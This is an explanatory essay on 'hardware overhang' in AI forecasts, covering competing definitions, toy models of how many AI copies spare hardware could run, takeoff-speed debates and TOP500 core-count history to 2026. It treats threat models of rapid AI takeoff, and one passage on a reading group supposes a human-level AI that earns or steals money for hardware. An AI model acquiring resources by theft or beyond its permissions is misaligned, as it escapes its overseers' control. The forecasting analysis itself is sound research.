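# Hardware overhang: memory, core counts and the cost of computing in forecasts of advanced AI

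## What does "hardware overhang" mean?

In forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI), a hardware overhang is a situation in which large numbers of computers able to run an advanced AI system exist before anyone has written the software for it. When the software arrives, its use can expand at once, because nobody has to wait for factories to build the machines. Writers also use the terms "compute overhang" and "computing overhang", mostly for the same family of ideas.

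The World Wide Web spread in a similar way in the 1990s. In Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), Steve Newman attributes the speed of its spread to equipment already in place: computers in offices and homes, modems people had bought to reach AOL or company e-mail, and a worldwide telephone network to connect them. A household with that equipment needed only one new program, the browser.

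*Hardware overhang* (2018), by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, gives the most cited definition of the term for AI. There is an overhang if, when developers finish the software for powerful AI, the world already has the hardware to run many such systems. If the owners of that hardware use it for AI, there will probably be a great many powerful systems soon after the first. AI Impacts also describes the opposite case, in which the software is finished before the hardware is cheap. The first powerful system is then very expensive, and such systems stay rare until prices fall.

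The idea is older than this definition. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, argued in *Hard Takeoff* (2008) that computing hardware had run far ahead of the theory of AI, so people had very fast computers but did not know how to make them think. Two years later the philosopher Anders Sandberg used the phrase "hardware overhang" in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of a talk he and Carl Shulman had given on why AI that arrives late might arrive abruptly. Sandberg noted that the spare hardware could run many copies of the system, or equally a faster copy or a bigger one. Later definitions often leave out the last two options. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), an article in the philosophy journal *Think*, returned the emphasis to copying and described a scenario in which AIs soon outnumber human beings.

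### Running a system and training one

These authors all mean the hardware needed to run a finished system. Present AI systems must first be trained, which usually takes far more hardware, and much of the confusion about the term comes from this.

A modern AI system is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. A mid-sized language model may have 70 billion of them. In training, computers process a large amount of data and repeatedly make small corrections to the parameters until the network predicts the data well. Inference means using the trained network, for instance to answer a question. The parameters stay fixed during inference, and anyone with a copy of them and a suitable machine can run the system.

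The usual measure for both kinds of work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part, such as 2.5 × 3.1. A machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced in 2022 and now a common yardstick for AI computing, reaches about 10<sup>15</sup> (a million billion) FLOP/s on the short 16-bit numbers that AI programs often use.

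A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the network multiplies by each parameter roughly once and adds up the results, which makes about two FLOP per parameter. With 70 billion parameters that is 140 billion FLOP per token. Training costs about three times as much for each token, because the computer must also work out in which direction to correct every parameter. If developers train the same model on 10 trillion tokens, the bill is

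6 × (70 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × 10<sup>13</sup> = 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP,

or about 130 years of work for a single H100 at full speed. Developers therefore divide a training run among thousands of chips.

These chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which manufacturers first designed to draw the images in video games. A GPU can handle far more strands of work in parallel than an ordinary processor (Technology's Legal Edge, *Thread count*, 2021). A core is the part of a processor that carries out instructions. A laptop processor has around ten cores, while an H100 has 132 units that each contain many small arithmetic circuits. TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, also counts these units as cores, so a core in one machine can do far more work than a core in another.

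A chip's capacity for arithmetic is of little use if the model's parameters do not fit in memory. A computer's working memory, or RAM, holds the data that a program is currently using; laptops commonly have 16 gigabytes. AI chips have a faster kind beside them, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers build by stacking memory chips. The standard H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM. A model with seven billion parameters takes up 28 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in 32 bits (four bytes). A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which is more than one H100 can hold, so the operator must either spread the model over two chips or store each parameter in fewer bits.

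Training and inference also differ in how closely the chips must work together. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that training proceeds in steps, and that all the GPUs must exchange their results from one step before any of them can start the next. Separate copies of a finished model don't need to exchange results, so they can run in different buildings or countries. Scattered machines may therefore count towards the hardware available for running a system, but hardly at all towards the hardware available for training one.

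Two more terms describe how the requirements and the supply change over time. Algorithmic efficiency is how well a program performs with a given amount of computing, and it rises when the same result takes fewer FLOP. Price-performance is the amount of computing power or memory that a dollar buys. A $30,000 chip that does 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s gives about 33 billion FLOP/s per dollar, and a $160 memory module with 16 gigabytes gives 100 megabytes per dollar.

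### Two other meanings, and a dispute

Some authors define the overhang mainly by advances in algorithms rather than by the number of machines. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang*, a wiki entry on a forum where much of this debate has taken place, describes a situation in which new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than before. It gives the example of a benchmark production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining 43,000. The example covers only one well-defined kind of problem, and it gives no rate that can be applied to AI.

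Chess offers a case closer to AI. In 1997 the IBM supercomputer Deep Blue, with 30 processors and 480 special chess chips, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) estimates how slow a computer could be and still play at Kasparov's level with modern software. The estimate comes from thousands of games that limited how many positions Stockfish 8, a strong recent program, could examine. The paper translates those limits into the speeds of old computers. Stockfish needed about 68 million instructions per second, and a desktop computer with a 486 processor, on sale in 1994, delivered about 70 million. If the estimate is right, ordinary desktop computers were fast enough for champion-level chess three years before the match, and only the software was missing. The tests held memory constant, which the paper concedes may be unrealistic for very old machines.

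The term can also mean unused capacity for a much larger training run. *Are We in an AI Overhang?*, which the machine-learning researcher Andy Jones published in July 2020, shortly after OpenAI presented the language model GPT-3, defined an overhang as a period in which people have long been able to build transformative AI but haven't because nobody has realised it is possible. Jones worried that such a period was under way, and expected GPT-3 to prompt companies such as Google and Facebook to start projects a hundred times larger within months.

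In *Taboo "compute overhang"* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman proposed dropping the term or defining it at every use, because researchers used several different definitions. The friends he asked also disagreed about its meaning. Their most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. Stein-Perlman considers this definition useless. He argues that human-level AI could be trained on very little hardware with arbitrarily good methods, so the claim has no content until somebody specifies how good the methods are. If the term had to have one official definition, he would say there is an overhang to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs.

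Some people who replied to him disagreed. One commenter thought it important to be able to discuss the possibility that a few easily found insights would let developers build human-level AI with far less computing than the largest training runs so far, and conceded only that it is uncertain how long researchers would take to find them. Another objected that the proposed definition has little to do with how fast events would move once human-level AI exists, which was the question for which the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term in his book *Superintelligence*. That commenter suggested two terms, one for unused potential before the first system of human-level generality and one for the room that system would then have to improve its own algorithms. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (devrandom, 2024) returned to the AI Impacts definition because it matches the original use.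 A commenter on the AI Impacts blog, however, noted that people now use "overhang" less often to mean that inference is cheap.

Stein-Perlman's objection is good against the bare claim that "enough hardware exists", but much weaker against the AI Impacts definition, which concerns how much hardware is needed by whatever software actually arrives. He adds that forecasters should look at how much hardware a laboratory uses and could use, not at the world's supply. This seems right for training but is less clear for running a finished model, since the developer can sell, rent or publish it, and other people's machines then matter too.

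The term "overhang" is also used beyond hardware. Bostrom considered a "content overhang", a store of ready-made material from which a new system could learn. In *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, a reading group on his book, one participant thought that both the hardware and content overhangs had probably been used up already and were one-off events. In Second Thoughts, Newman includes in the untapped potential of 2022 digital text, office work that had already moved onto computers, and chip factories that could switch to making AI chips. However, a factory that can make chips next year does not allow the immediate expansion that existing chips do.

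### How the running and training senses come apart

The main senses of "hardware overhang" can be defined with two ratios. In the *running sense*, there is an overhang when *H*/*h* is large, where *H* is the computing power that people could turn to a new system when it arrives and *h* is the power one copy needs to work at a useful speed. This ratio is the number of copies that can run at once, given enough memory. In the *training sense*, there is an overhang when *C*<sub>max</sub>/*C* is well above one, where *C* is the FLOP used in the largest training run so far and *C*<sub>max</sub> is the most FLOP a developer could soon use in one run on existing hardware.

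Whether there is an overhang can depend on which sense of the term is used. Meta trained Llama 3 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on about 24,000 GPUs. In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, devrandom assumes that one H100 GPU can produce about 2,000 tokens per second with this model and that a copy needs 40 tokens per second to be useful. Each chip could then run 50 copies, and the training cluster alone could run 50 × 24,000 = 1.2 million. (Commenters objected that memory would set a lower limit, since each running copy also has to store its own working context.) Suppose a model with these proportions were the first powerful AI, and no developer could assemble more than 24,000 chips. There would be an enormous overhang in the running sense, because the same chips could run about a million copies as soon as training ended, but none in the training sense, because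 nobody could carry out a bigger training run.

There can also be an overhang for training but little or no overhang for running copies. A developer might own 100,000 chips, train a system on 10,000 of them, and need 1,000 chips to run each copy of the finished system. The developer could immediately train on ten times as many chips, which is an overhang in the training sense. But all the chips together would run only 100 copies, which is close to the case that AI Impacts contrasts with an overhang, where the system is expensive and rare.

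Better algorithms, the subject of the LessWrong definition, can change both situations without new hardware. An algorithm that halves *h* doubles the number of copies, and one that halves the FLOP needed for a given result lets smaller developers achieve that result. Algorithmic progress is therefore one of the causes of an overhang and need not count as a third kind.

### The questions of fact

Whether an overhang exists, or is likely, depends on how these quantities have moved and on which of them moved first.

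- *H* depends on how fast processors, core counts and memory have grown and what they cost, and also on how much of the existing stock is fit for the purpose. The chess experiment's author warns that older machines may be unable to run a program written for GPUs with large memories, however many of those machines there are.
- For *h*, forecasters long had no AI system to measure and took the human brain as a stand-in. When did computers reach the brain's estimated capacity, and did the software then lag behind? For systems that now exist, how much computing and memory does one copy take?
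- *C* depends on what developers have spent on training, and on how far better algorithms have reduced the FLOP that a given result requires.
- The gap between *C* and *C*<sub>max</sub> depends on whether large amounts of suitable computing power stand idle or serve less valuable purposes, and on whether a pause in AI development would widen it, as some writers fear.

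## Why would hardware that waits for software make advanced AI arrive suddenly?

The argument that a late AI would probably also be an abrupt one comes from a talk that Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg gave in Munich in October 2010. They began with a forecast that several futurists had published in one version or another, and which they called the "hardware argument". In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg sets it out as follows:

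- Moore's law, the historical doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, will make processors with the capacity of a human brain cheap by, for example, 2040.
- Within 30 years of that date, somebody will build human-level AI.
- Human-level AI will lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems, and those design better ones again.
- An intelligence explosion will therefore happen by 2070.

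In their 2010 conference paper *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg attributed versions of the argument to the roboticist Hans Moravec, among others. They also cut the wait between cheap hardware and AI to two decades and gave 2060 as the latest likely date for human-level AI.

Sandberg considered the hardware forecast quite plausible and the intelligence explosion moderately plausible. Critics mostly attack the step from cheap hardware to AI, since people can have a fast computer without knowing how to program it to be intelligent. Much of the talk covered evidence on this step. Better hardware had clearly helped with chess, text processing and computer vision, but in many fields the link was weak, and new software often brought bigger improvements. Since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold,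 but machines had not become more intelligent on anything like that scale.

Sandberg's explanation is that AI research has serial bottlenecks, meaning steps that must follow one another. Researchers need rare insights, and they cannot design the next experiment until they have the results of the last one. He doubts that 10,000 people working for one year could beat 1,000 people working for ten.

How suddenly advanced AI arrives depends on whether hardware or software is ready last. If researchers are only waiting for hardware, they will build the first human-level AI as soon as the largest projects can afford it, on something like a national supercomputer or Google's servers. Few machines will be left over for a second copy, and the number of copies can grow only as fast as the supply of hardware. If researchers are waiting for software, hardware will keep improving for years after it is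 good enough, so there will be far more computing power than the first AI needs. Sandberg concludes that optimists about software should expect an early and fairly gradual transition, and pessimists a late and very sharp one. He found it hard to argue coherently for a transition that is both late and smooth.

He thought the late case dangerous because decades of disappointing results would leave most societies unprepared, and the first developer would have strong reasons to cut corners on safety. He saw problems with each remedy he considered. One was to slow Moore's law deliberately, but he asked who would want to do that. Another was to speed up brain emulation, the simulation of a scanned human brain on a computer, in the hope that it would arrive while hardware was still scarce. But if neuroscience was the bottleneck, emulations would also arrive late, when the same spare hardware would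 be available. *Superintelligence 27*, notes from the reading group on Bostrom's book, adds that emulations might run less efficiently than other AI, which would leave less of an overhang.

### The delay as arithmetic

A small model makes the size of the effect easier to see. Let *H* be the year in which a given budget first buys enough hardware to run one copy of a human-level AI, and *S* the year in which the software arrives. (In this section *H* is a date, not a quantity of computing power.) If price-performance doubles every *d* years, then in year *S* the same budget runs

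*N* = 2<sup>(*S* − *H*)/*d*</sup> copies.

With *d* = 2 and a delay of 20 years there are ten doublings, so *N* = 1,024. If the budget is $100 million, one copy now costs about $98,000, and many organisations that could never have paid for the first one can buy their own. With no delay, *N* = 1, and the laboratory must wait two years before it can afford a second copy. The result depends heavily on how fast hardware improves:

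| Delay (*S* − *H*) | Doubling every 2 years | Every 3 years | Every 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 copy | 1 copy | 1 copy |
| 10 years | 32 | 10 | 6 |
| 20 years | 1,024 | 102 | 32 |
| 30 years | 32,768 | 1,024 | 181 |

In this model, once the software exists, the budget runs the same number of copies in any given year whether the software came early or late. Twenty years after *H*, that number is 1,024. If the software came early, people have had two decades, starting with one copy, then two, then four, to find out what the systems do and write laws about them. If it arrives only then, they go from no copies to 1,024 at once. After that, the number grows at the same rate in both cases, so only the initial jump is sudden, and any faster growth afterwards needs a separate cause.

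The date *H* also depends on who is paying. A government with $1 billion to spend can buy a million times as much hardware as a household with $1,000. A million is about 20 doublings, so with *d* = 2 the government reaches *H* about 40 years before the household. This is a problem for the gradual half of Sandberg's conclusion. The hardware argument allows up to 30 years between *cheap* brain-scale processors and AI, which at two years per doubling is already enough for 32,768 copies. Forecasters have grounds to expect a smooth start only if they expect the software almost as soon as the richest projects can afford the machines.

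The model also assumes that people can write software without needing hardware. That is wrong for systems that developers must train, because training needs hardware, which can then run copies of the system, about a million in the Llama 3 example. Trained systems can therefore have an overhang in the running sense even if *S* follows as soon as training becomes affordable.

### More copies, faster copies or a larger system

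Suppose the delay has left a laboratory with 1,024 times the hardware that one copy needs. It could run 1,024 copies at ordinary speed or, if the program allowed it, 32 copies at 32 times that speed or one copy at 1,024 times that speed. The single copy would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. The laboratory could also use the hardware to run a larger system. These options have different effects, but Sandberg treats them together and takes an AI's "effective intelligence" to be proportional to the hardware it runs on.

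Copies of an AI suit work that people can divide into separate tasks, such as answering a million letters or checking a thousand proofs. The copies all have the same abilities, so if one lacks the understanding to solve a problem, the rest may well lack it too.

Speed helps with a long chain of reasoning in which every step needs the one before. Extra chips do not automatically provide it, though, because a calculation that has to proceed in strict order runs no faster on 1,024 chips than on one. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, borrows an illustration from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues: if programmers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm but not the remaining tenth, the whole can never run more than ten times as fast. In general, if a share *p* of the work runs *s* times as fast, the total gain is

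1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

With *p* = 0.9 and *s* = 1,024 the gain is 9.9, so nearly all the extra hardware is wasted.

A larger system might understand what none of the copies can. But adding machines does not enlarge a finished neural network. The developer has to train a new one, so this option depends on an overhang in the training sense. (Letting a finished model work longer on each question is a partial exception, since that can improve its answers without new training.)

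The philosopher Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power rose exponentially while performance rose only linearly. If that pattern holds, a thousandfold increase in hardware, which is about ten doublings, improves performance by only about ten times as much as a single doubling does.

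The chess and Go figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the survey measures them in Elo points. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and 800 points about a hundred to one, so when Elo rises linearly, the odds of winning grow exponentially. Thorstad is right that a thousandfold gain in hardware does not imply a thousandfold gain in intelligence, but whether the gain in intelligence counts as small depends on the scale used to measure it, and the survey does not settle which scale to use.

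### From "hard takeoff" to Bostrom's equation

Writers on AI risk use "takeoff" for the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. A hard takeoff is one that happens too fast for people to respond. Two years before the Munich talk, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* pointed to the gap between fast computers and poor AI theory. One reader objected that someone who cannot make quantitative predictions has no basis for saying that the process might take an hour or a day but not six months. Another thought that if the jump comes only when an AI can rewrite an AI textbook, people might have years or decades of warning. The delay model does not fully answer either reader. It gives the size of the jump in the number of copies, and that jump takes about as long as copying files, but the model does not give how soon those copies would produce anything smarter than themselves.

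The phrase "hardware overhang" appears in *Hard Takeoff*, in December 2008. In his October 2010 summary, Sandberg used it for spare hardware that could run many copies of an AI. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon likewise wrote in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012) that the population of digital minds could expand to fill the available hardware. Muehlhauser and Bostrom later wrote in *Why We Need Friendly AI* that a "computing overhang" could exist if hardware keeps improving while the algorithms for general intelligence prove extremely hard to find. They expected digital minds that might run thousands or millions of times faster than human ones.

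Yudkowsky's later work focused less on the initial jump. In *New report*, the post announcing his paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he identified the key issue as the return on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further improvement an AI gets from using more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms to improve minds. The paper considers the returns to brain size, speed and population separately, whereas Sandberg combines them into a single "effective intelligence".

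Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) places hardware in a wider account of takeoff. As the reading group summarises the fourth chapter in *Superintelligence 6*, he writes

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance,

where optimization power is the effort that goes into improving a system and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. For hardware, Bostrom thinks recalcitrance could be low, because a project might grow by orders of magnitude simply by buying more machines. If demand from AI then drove prices up, manufacturers might also expand capacity quickly. Only the purchases draw on an overhang; new factories take years. Bostrom judged a takeoff lasting minutes to days (fast) or months to years (moderate) more likely than one lasting decades.

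Spare hardware alone cannot support that conclusion, since a project can buy up the existing stock only once. Bostrom attributes continued acceleration to the optimization power in his equation, which he expects to rise as people invest more and later as the AI does more of the work of improving itself. Thorstad considers the hardware scenario plausible but over-interpreted. He points out that computers have already had decades of rapid hardware growth without an intelligence explosion. That is a fair reply to anyone who expects hardware growth alone to produce one, but the overhang argument is about what happens when human-level software is added, and those decades had no such software.

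### Would weaker systems use the hardware first?

The toy model treats *S* and *H* as independent dates, but real researchers use the hardware they have, which makes a long delay less likely. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, describes several ways hardware and software progress interact. Faster processors let a given method do more, as when neural networks gained parameters and learned from larger data sets. They also let researchers run more experiments, and more varied ones, in the same time. If human-level hardware became cheap while the software was still missing, researchers would therefore search for the software faster than before, which would tend to bring *S* closer to *H*. Sandberg acknowledged this link but thought it too weak to overcome the shortage of insights.

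Brundage's account also includes an effect in the opposite direction, in which software can make more hardware usable. DistBelief, a system that Google researchers described in 2012, let deep-learning programs use large clusters of computers. Such software makes clusters that were barely usable for deep learning available all at once.

Several members of the reading group doubted that there would still be spare hardware when human-level AI arrived. One of them argued in *Superintelligence 6* that hardware is cheap and helpful, and can to some extent replace good software, so it would be surprising if the developers were not already using a lot of it. Developers can buy more computers before they have human-level AI. Deep Blue's builders, for example, used 480 special chips to make up for having weaker software than Stockfish.

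The model can include this effect. Let *f* be the share of hardware growth, counted in doublings, that developers absorb by designing more demanding systems. Then

*N* = 2<sup>(1 − *f*)(*S* − *H*)/*d*</sup>.

With a delay of 20 years and *d* = 2, there are 1,024 copies if developers absorb none of the doublings (*f* = 0), 32 if they absorb half, and one if they absorb them all.

Another participant suggested two ways around the objection. First, the right algorithm might be so different from its predecessors that it does not work at all until it is complete, so no amount of hardware would have helped the weaker systems. The participant admitted that this still leaves the discontinuity in AI progress to be explained, and that the overhang can no longer be the reason for it. Second, a human-level AI might earn or steal the money for hardware that its makers could not afford. That seemed possible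 for nine men in a basement, but less so for a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which would already have had the money.

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Paul Christiano extend this doubt to AI development as a whole. Hanson debated Yudkowsky in 2008 and, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts, expected AI to develop like earlier economic revolutions, over decades or centuries, with each invention building on the last. Christiano argued in his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will build a slightly less capable one, which will already have large effects on the economy. On that view, investors would buy hardware for the weaker systems, so it would already be in use when the best system arrived. In Christiano's "slow" takeoff, which is still quick by ordinary standards, world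 output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year.

However, a company that runs last year's model on 100,000 chips can load this year's model onto the same chips as soon as it has been trained. In the running sense there is still an overhang, and it may even be larger than it would have been without the weaker systems, because their customers paid for the chips. Christiano's argument does imply that people would notice a smaller change. The new copies replace systems that were already doing useful work, so the world gains only the difference between the two models. If each model is slightly better than the last, even a million new copies would make only a modest difference. The dispute then depends on whether a small improvement in software can push a system past a threshold of usefulness, which can't be determined from the number of chips.

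### Do more copies mean faster progress?

If 10,000 human researchers cannot do in one year what 1,000 do in ten, there is no obvious reason why 10,000 copies of an AI researcher could. Sandberg's case for a late AI rests on serial bottlenecks, and the same bottlenecks would slow the intelligence explosion he expects to follow. Copies that think faster or have better insights would avoid some of these bottlenecks, but experiments would still take time. Advanced AI could also arrive abruptly without an intelligence explosion. A million new AI workers able to do office jobs would disrupt the labour market even if they never improved their own design.

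Sandberg gives a longer list of possible limits on how fast intelligence can amplify itself: available hardware, investment, experiments, software complexity, bandwidth and signal delays due to the speed of light. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel quote the list and try to refute it in IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*. An overhang removes only the hardware limit, and perhaps for a while the need for investment. Thorstad argues that one remaining bottleneck is enough to slow the whole process. His hardware examples are mines, factories and power supplies, which nobody can make thousands of times more efficient overnight. These become a major constraint only once AI systems have filled the machines that already exist.

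Thorstad also argues that discoveries become harder as a field uses up the easy ones. He cites an economic study which found that research productivity in the semiconductor industry fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, so the industry kept Moore's law going only by vastly increasing its research effort. A sudden 1,024-fold increase in researchers would more than offset two further falls of that size (18 × 18 = 324), if the AI copies were as good as human engineers and could work in parallel. But this too would be a one-time gain, which later falls in productivity would erode.

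Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* proposes that useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the "parallelization technology" needed to divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. Software that organises teams of AI agents is one example. This technology has usually improved fast enough that the shortage of researchers was the tighter limit. An overhang could make parallelization technology the tighter limit within days, because copying an AI is much easier than reorganising research for a thousand times as many participants.

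The copies would also need computing power for their experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a standard economic formula in which researchers and computing can replace each other only imperfectly. If the two have equal weight, *n* times as many researchers with the same computing for experiments speed up progress by a factor of

(½*n*<sup>ρ</sup> + ½)<sup>1/ρ</sup>,

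where ρ measures how easily one can stand in for the other. With ρ = −0.2, a value that Forethought uses as an illustration, 1,024 times as many researchers make progress about 10 times as fast, and an unlimited number make it only about 30 times as fast. That is a severe loss from a thousandfold increase in labour. It would still compress ten years of software progress into one year with 1,024 times the researchers, or into four months at the ceiling, and Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers it plausible that progress would go on accelerating even on fixed hardware. Everything here depends on ρ: at −1 the ceiling would be a factor of two, and a thousand copies would make hardly more difference than ten.

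## How fast have core counts grown, and how many cores can an AI program use?

The longest consistent record of large computers is the TOP500 list, which has appeared every June and November since 1993. To be listed, owners run a standard program, High Performance Linpack (HPL), which solves a huge set of linear equations with 64-bit numbers, and submit the speed they reach. The table combines TOP500's history of the machines that have led the list with figures from individual lists, including TOP500 (1997), TOP500's *November 2004* (2004) and TOP500's *June 2022* (2022). The prefixes giga, tera, peta and exa stand for 10<sup>9</sup>, 10<sup>12</sup>, 10<sup>15</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup>. The last column is the speed divided by the number of cores.

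| Machine | List | Cores | Speed on HPL | GigaFLOP/s per core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CM-5 | June 1993 | 1,024 | 59.7 gigaFLOP/s | 0.06 |
| ASCI Red | June 1997 | 7,264 | 1.07 teraFLOP/s | 0.15 |
| Earth Simulator | June 2002 | 5,120 | 35.9 teraFLOP/s | 7.0 |
| BlueGene/L | November 2004 | 32,768 | 70.7 teraFLOP/s | 2.2 |
| Sequoia | June 2012 | 1,572,864 | 16.3 petaFLOP/s | 10.4 |
| Titan (with GPUs) | November 2012 | 560,640 | 17.6 petaFLOP/s | 31.4 |
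| Sunway TaihuLight | June 2016 | 10,649,600 | 93.0 petaFLOP/s | 8.7 |
| Fugaku | November 2020 | 7,630,848 | 442 petaFLOP/s | 57.9 |
| Frontier (with GPUs) | June 2022 | 8,730,112 | 1.102 exaFLOP/s | 126 |
| El Capitan (with GPUs) | November 2024 | 11,039,616 | 1.742 exaFLOP/s | 158 |
| LineShine | June and November 2026 | 13,789,440 | 2.198 exaFLOP/s | 159 |

From CM-5 to LineShine, a Chinese machine in Shenzhen, the core count rose about 13,500-fold in 33 years. That is 13.7 doublings, or one every 2.4 years. Speed rose 37-million-fold and doubled about every 16 months. So a little over half of the doublings in speed came from more cores, and the rest from each core doing more.

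The 2.4-year figure is a poor guide to any particular decade. Between 1993 and 2002, the leading machine's core count grew only fivefold. From BlueGene/L to TaihuLight, it doubled about every 17 months. In the ten years after TaihuLight, it rose by just 29%, while speed rose nearly 24-fold. Extrapolating the 2004–2016 trend would have predicted a leading machine with more than a billion cores by now.

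Two machines account for nearly all of the recent rise in the average core count across the 500 machines on the TOP500 list. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) gives an average of 305,354 cores per system in June 2026, up from 270,522 six months before. LineShine adds about 27,600 to the average, and HPC7, a new machine at the Italian energy company Eni, adds another 6,900.

The record also has gaps because the list includes only machines whose owners submit a result. When insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) reported on the November 2025 list, China was known to have several exaFLOP/s-class machines but no longer took part. One Chinese machine, LineShine, appeared on the list the following June. The leaders' core counts since about 2020 are therefore minimum figures for the world's largest scientific computers.

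### Why manufacturers turned from faster clocks to more cores

A processor works in time with a clock, and for decades the easiest way to make a program faster was to wait for a processor with a faster clock. Hitachi's SR2201, the leader in June 1996, had processors running at 150 megahertz (million ticks per second). By November 2004, Tungsten, an American machine in tenth place, used ordinary Intel processors running at 3.06 gigahertz, about 20 times as fast. Twenty-two years after Tungsten, LineShine's processors run at 1.55 gigahertz, about half the speed of Tungsten's.

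The reason is heat. The power that a switching transistor uses is roughly

*P* = *C* × *V*<sup>2</sup> × *f*,

where *C* is its electrical capacitance, *V* the voltage and *f* the clock frequency. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens if engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor, and the voltage with it, by a factor *k*. Capacitance falls by *k* and the transistor can switch *k* times as fast, so its power falls by *k*<sup>2</sup>. But *k*<sup>2</sup> times as many transistors now fit on the same area, and the chip as a whole gets no hotter. With *k* = 1.4, each generation brought twice the transistors and a clock 40% faster for the same power. Engineers call this Dennard scaling.

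Dennard scaling ended in the mid-2000s, because below a certain voltage transistors no longer switch off properly and leak current. Manufacturers could keep shrinking transistors but could hardly lower the voltage further. If the voltage stays the same while the clock frequency rises by 40%, each smaller transistor uses as much power as before, and a chip with twice as many of them gives off twice the heat.

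Adding cores offered a way to increase performance with little extra power. A processor with a slower clock can run at a somewhat lower voltage, so over a limited range its power falls roughly with the cube of its frequency. Two cores at 80% of full speed then use 2 × 0.8<sup>3</sup> = 1.02 times the power of one core at full speed, and can do 1.6 times the work. But somebody has to divide the work between them, and a program written as one sequence of instructions runs 20% slower on such a chip.

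BlueGene/L traded core speed for core count on a large scale. Its cores ran at only 0.7 gigahertz, and each was less than a third as fast as one of the Earth Simulator's, but it had 6.4 times as many and was about twice as fast overall. However, more cores did not fully make up for the lost gains in clock speed. The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* dates a slowdown in the whole list's performance growth to 2008 and attributes it to the end of Dennard scaling.

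A LineShine core is about 70 times as fast as a BlueGene/L core, even though clock rates have hardly improved, because each core now works on many numbers at once. Dividing each machine's theoretical peak speed by its number of cores and its clock rate gives four operations per tick for a BlueGene/L core and 128 for a LineShine core. To keep LineShine fully occupied, a program must supply about 1.8 billion arithmetic operations (13.8 million cores × 128) at every tick, none of which depends on the result of another, so the work has to be divided into far more parts than there are cores.

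### What TOP500 counts as a core

On a machine with GPUs, most of the listed cores are units inside the GPUs. Each node of Summit, the leader from 2018 to 2019, has two processors with 22 cores each and six Nvidia GPUs with 80 "streaming multiprocessors" each, or 44 + 480 = 524 units in total. TOP500 lists 2,414,592 cores for Summit, which is exactly 524 for each of 4,608 nodes. The same arithmetic works for Eagle, a Microsoft machine in seventh place. If each of its nodes has two 48-core processors and eight H100 chips with 132 units each, its 2,073,600 cores correspond to 1,800 nodes and 14,400 H100s.

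Nvidia defines "core" differently in its specifications, counting each small arithmetic circuit as one. By that count, an H100 has 16,896 cores and Eagle has about 243 million.

Comparing core counts between machines with and without accelerators (GPUs and similar chips that work alongside ordinary processors) can therefore be very misleading. TOP500's *June 2016* (2016) lists Titan, which has GPUs, and Sequoia, which has no accelerators, at almost the same speed (17.6 and 17.2 petaFLOP/s), but Sequoia has 2.8 times as many cores. In 2026 the difference seems to have disappeared. LineShine uses no accelerators, yet its cores are as fast as El Capitan's in HPL, at about 159 gigaFLOP/s each. Dividing the listed cores by the cores per chip gives about 45,000 chips in each machine.

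AI programs, however, mostly use shorter numbers than HPL does, and some machines gain much more speed from shorter numbers than others. A second benchmark, HPL-MxP, allows 16-bit or even 8-bit arithmetic for most of the calculation and then corrects the result to full accuracy. According to TOP500, LineShine runs HPL-MxP 3.6 times as fast as HPL, and El Capitan runs it 9.6 times as fast. CHIE-4, which the Japanese company SoftBank built from Nvidia's B200 chips, runs it 24.4 times as fast. LineShine has 21 times as many cores as CHIE-4 and is 16 times as fast in HPL, but only 2.4 times as fast in HPL-MxP. A machine's core count is therefore nearly useless for estimating how much AI it could run unless one also knows what kind of core it has.

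### The November 2026 list and the clusters missing from it

TOP500 published its 68th list on 16 November 2026. The ten fastest machines were the same as in June, and only 27 of the 500 were new, which TOP500 (2026) calls the lowest number ever "by a wide margin". Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reports that the combined speed of all 500 rose by 4.4% in six months to 19.57 exaFLOP/s. It had risen by 25% in the previous six months, though LineShine alone supplied more than half of that increase.

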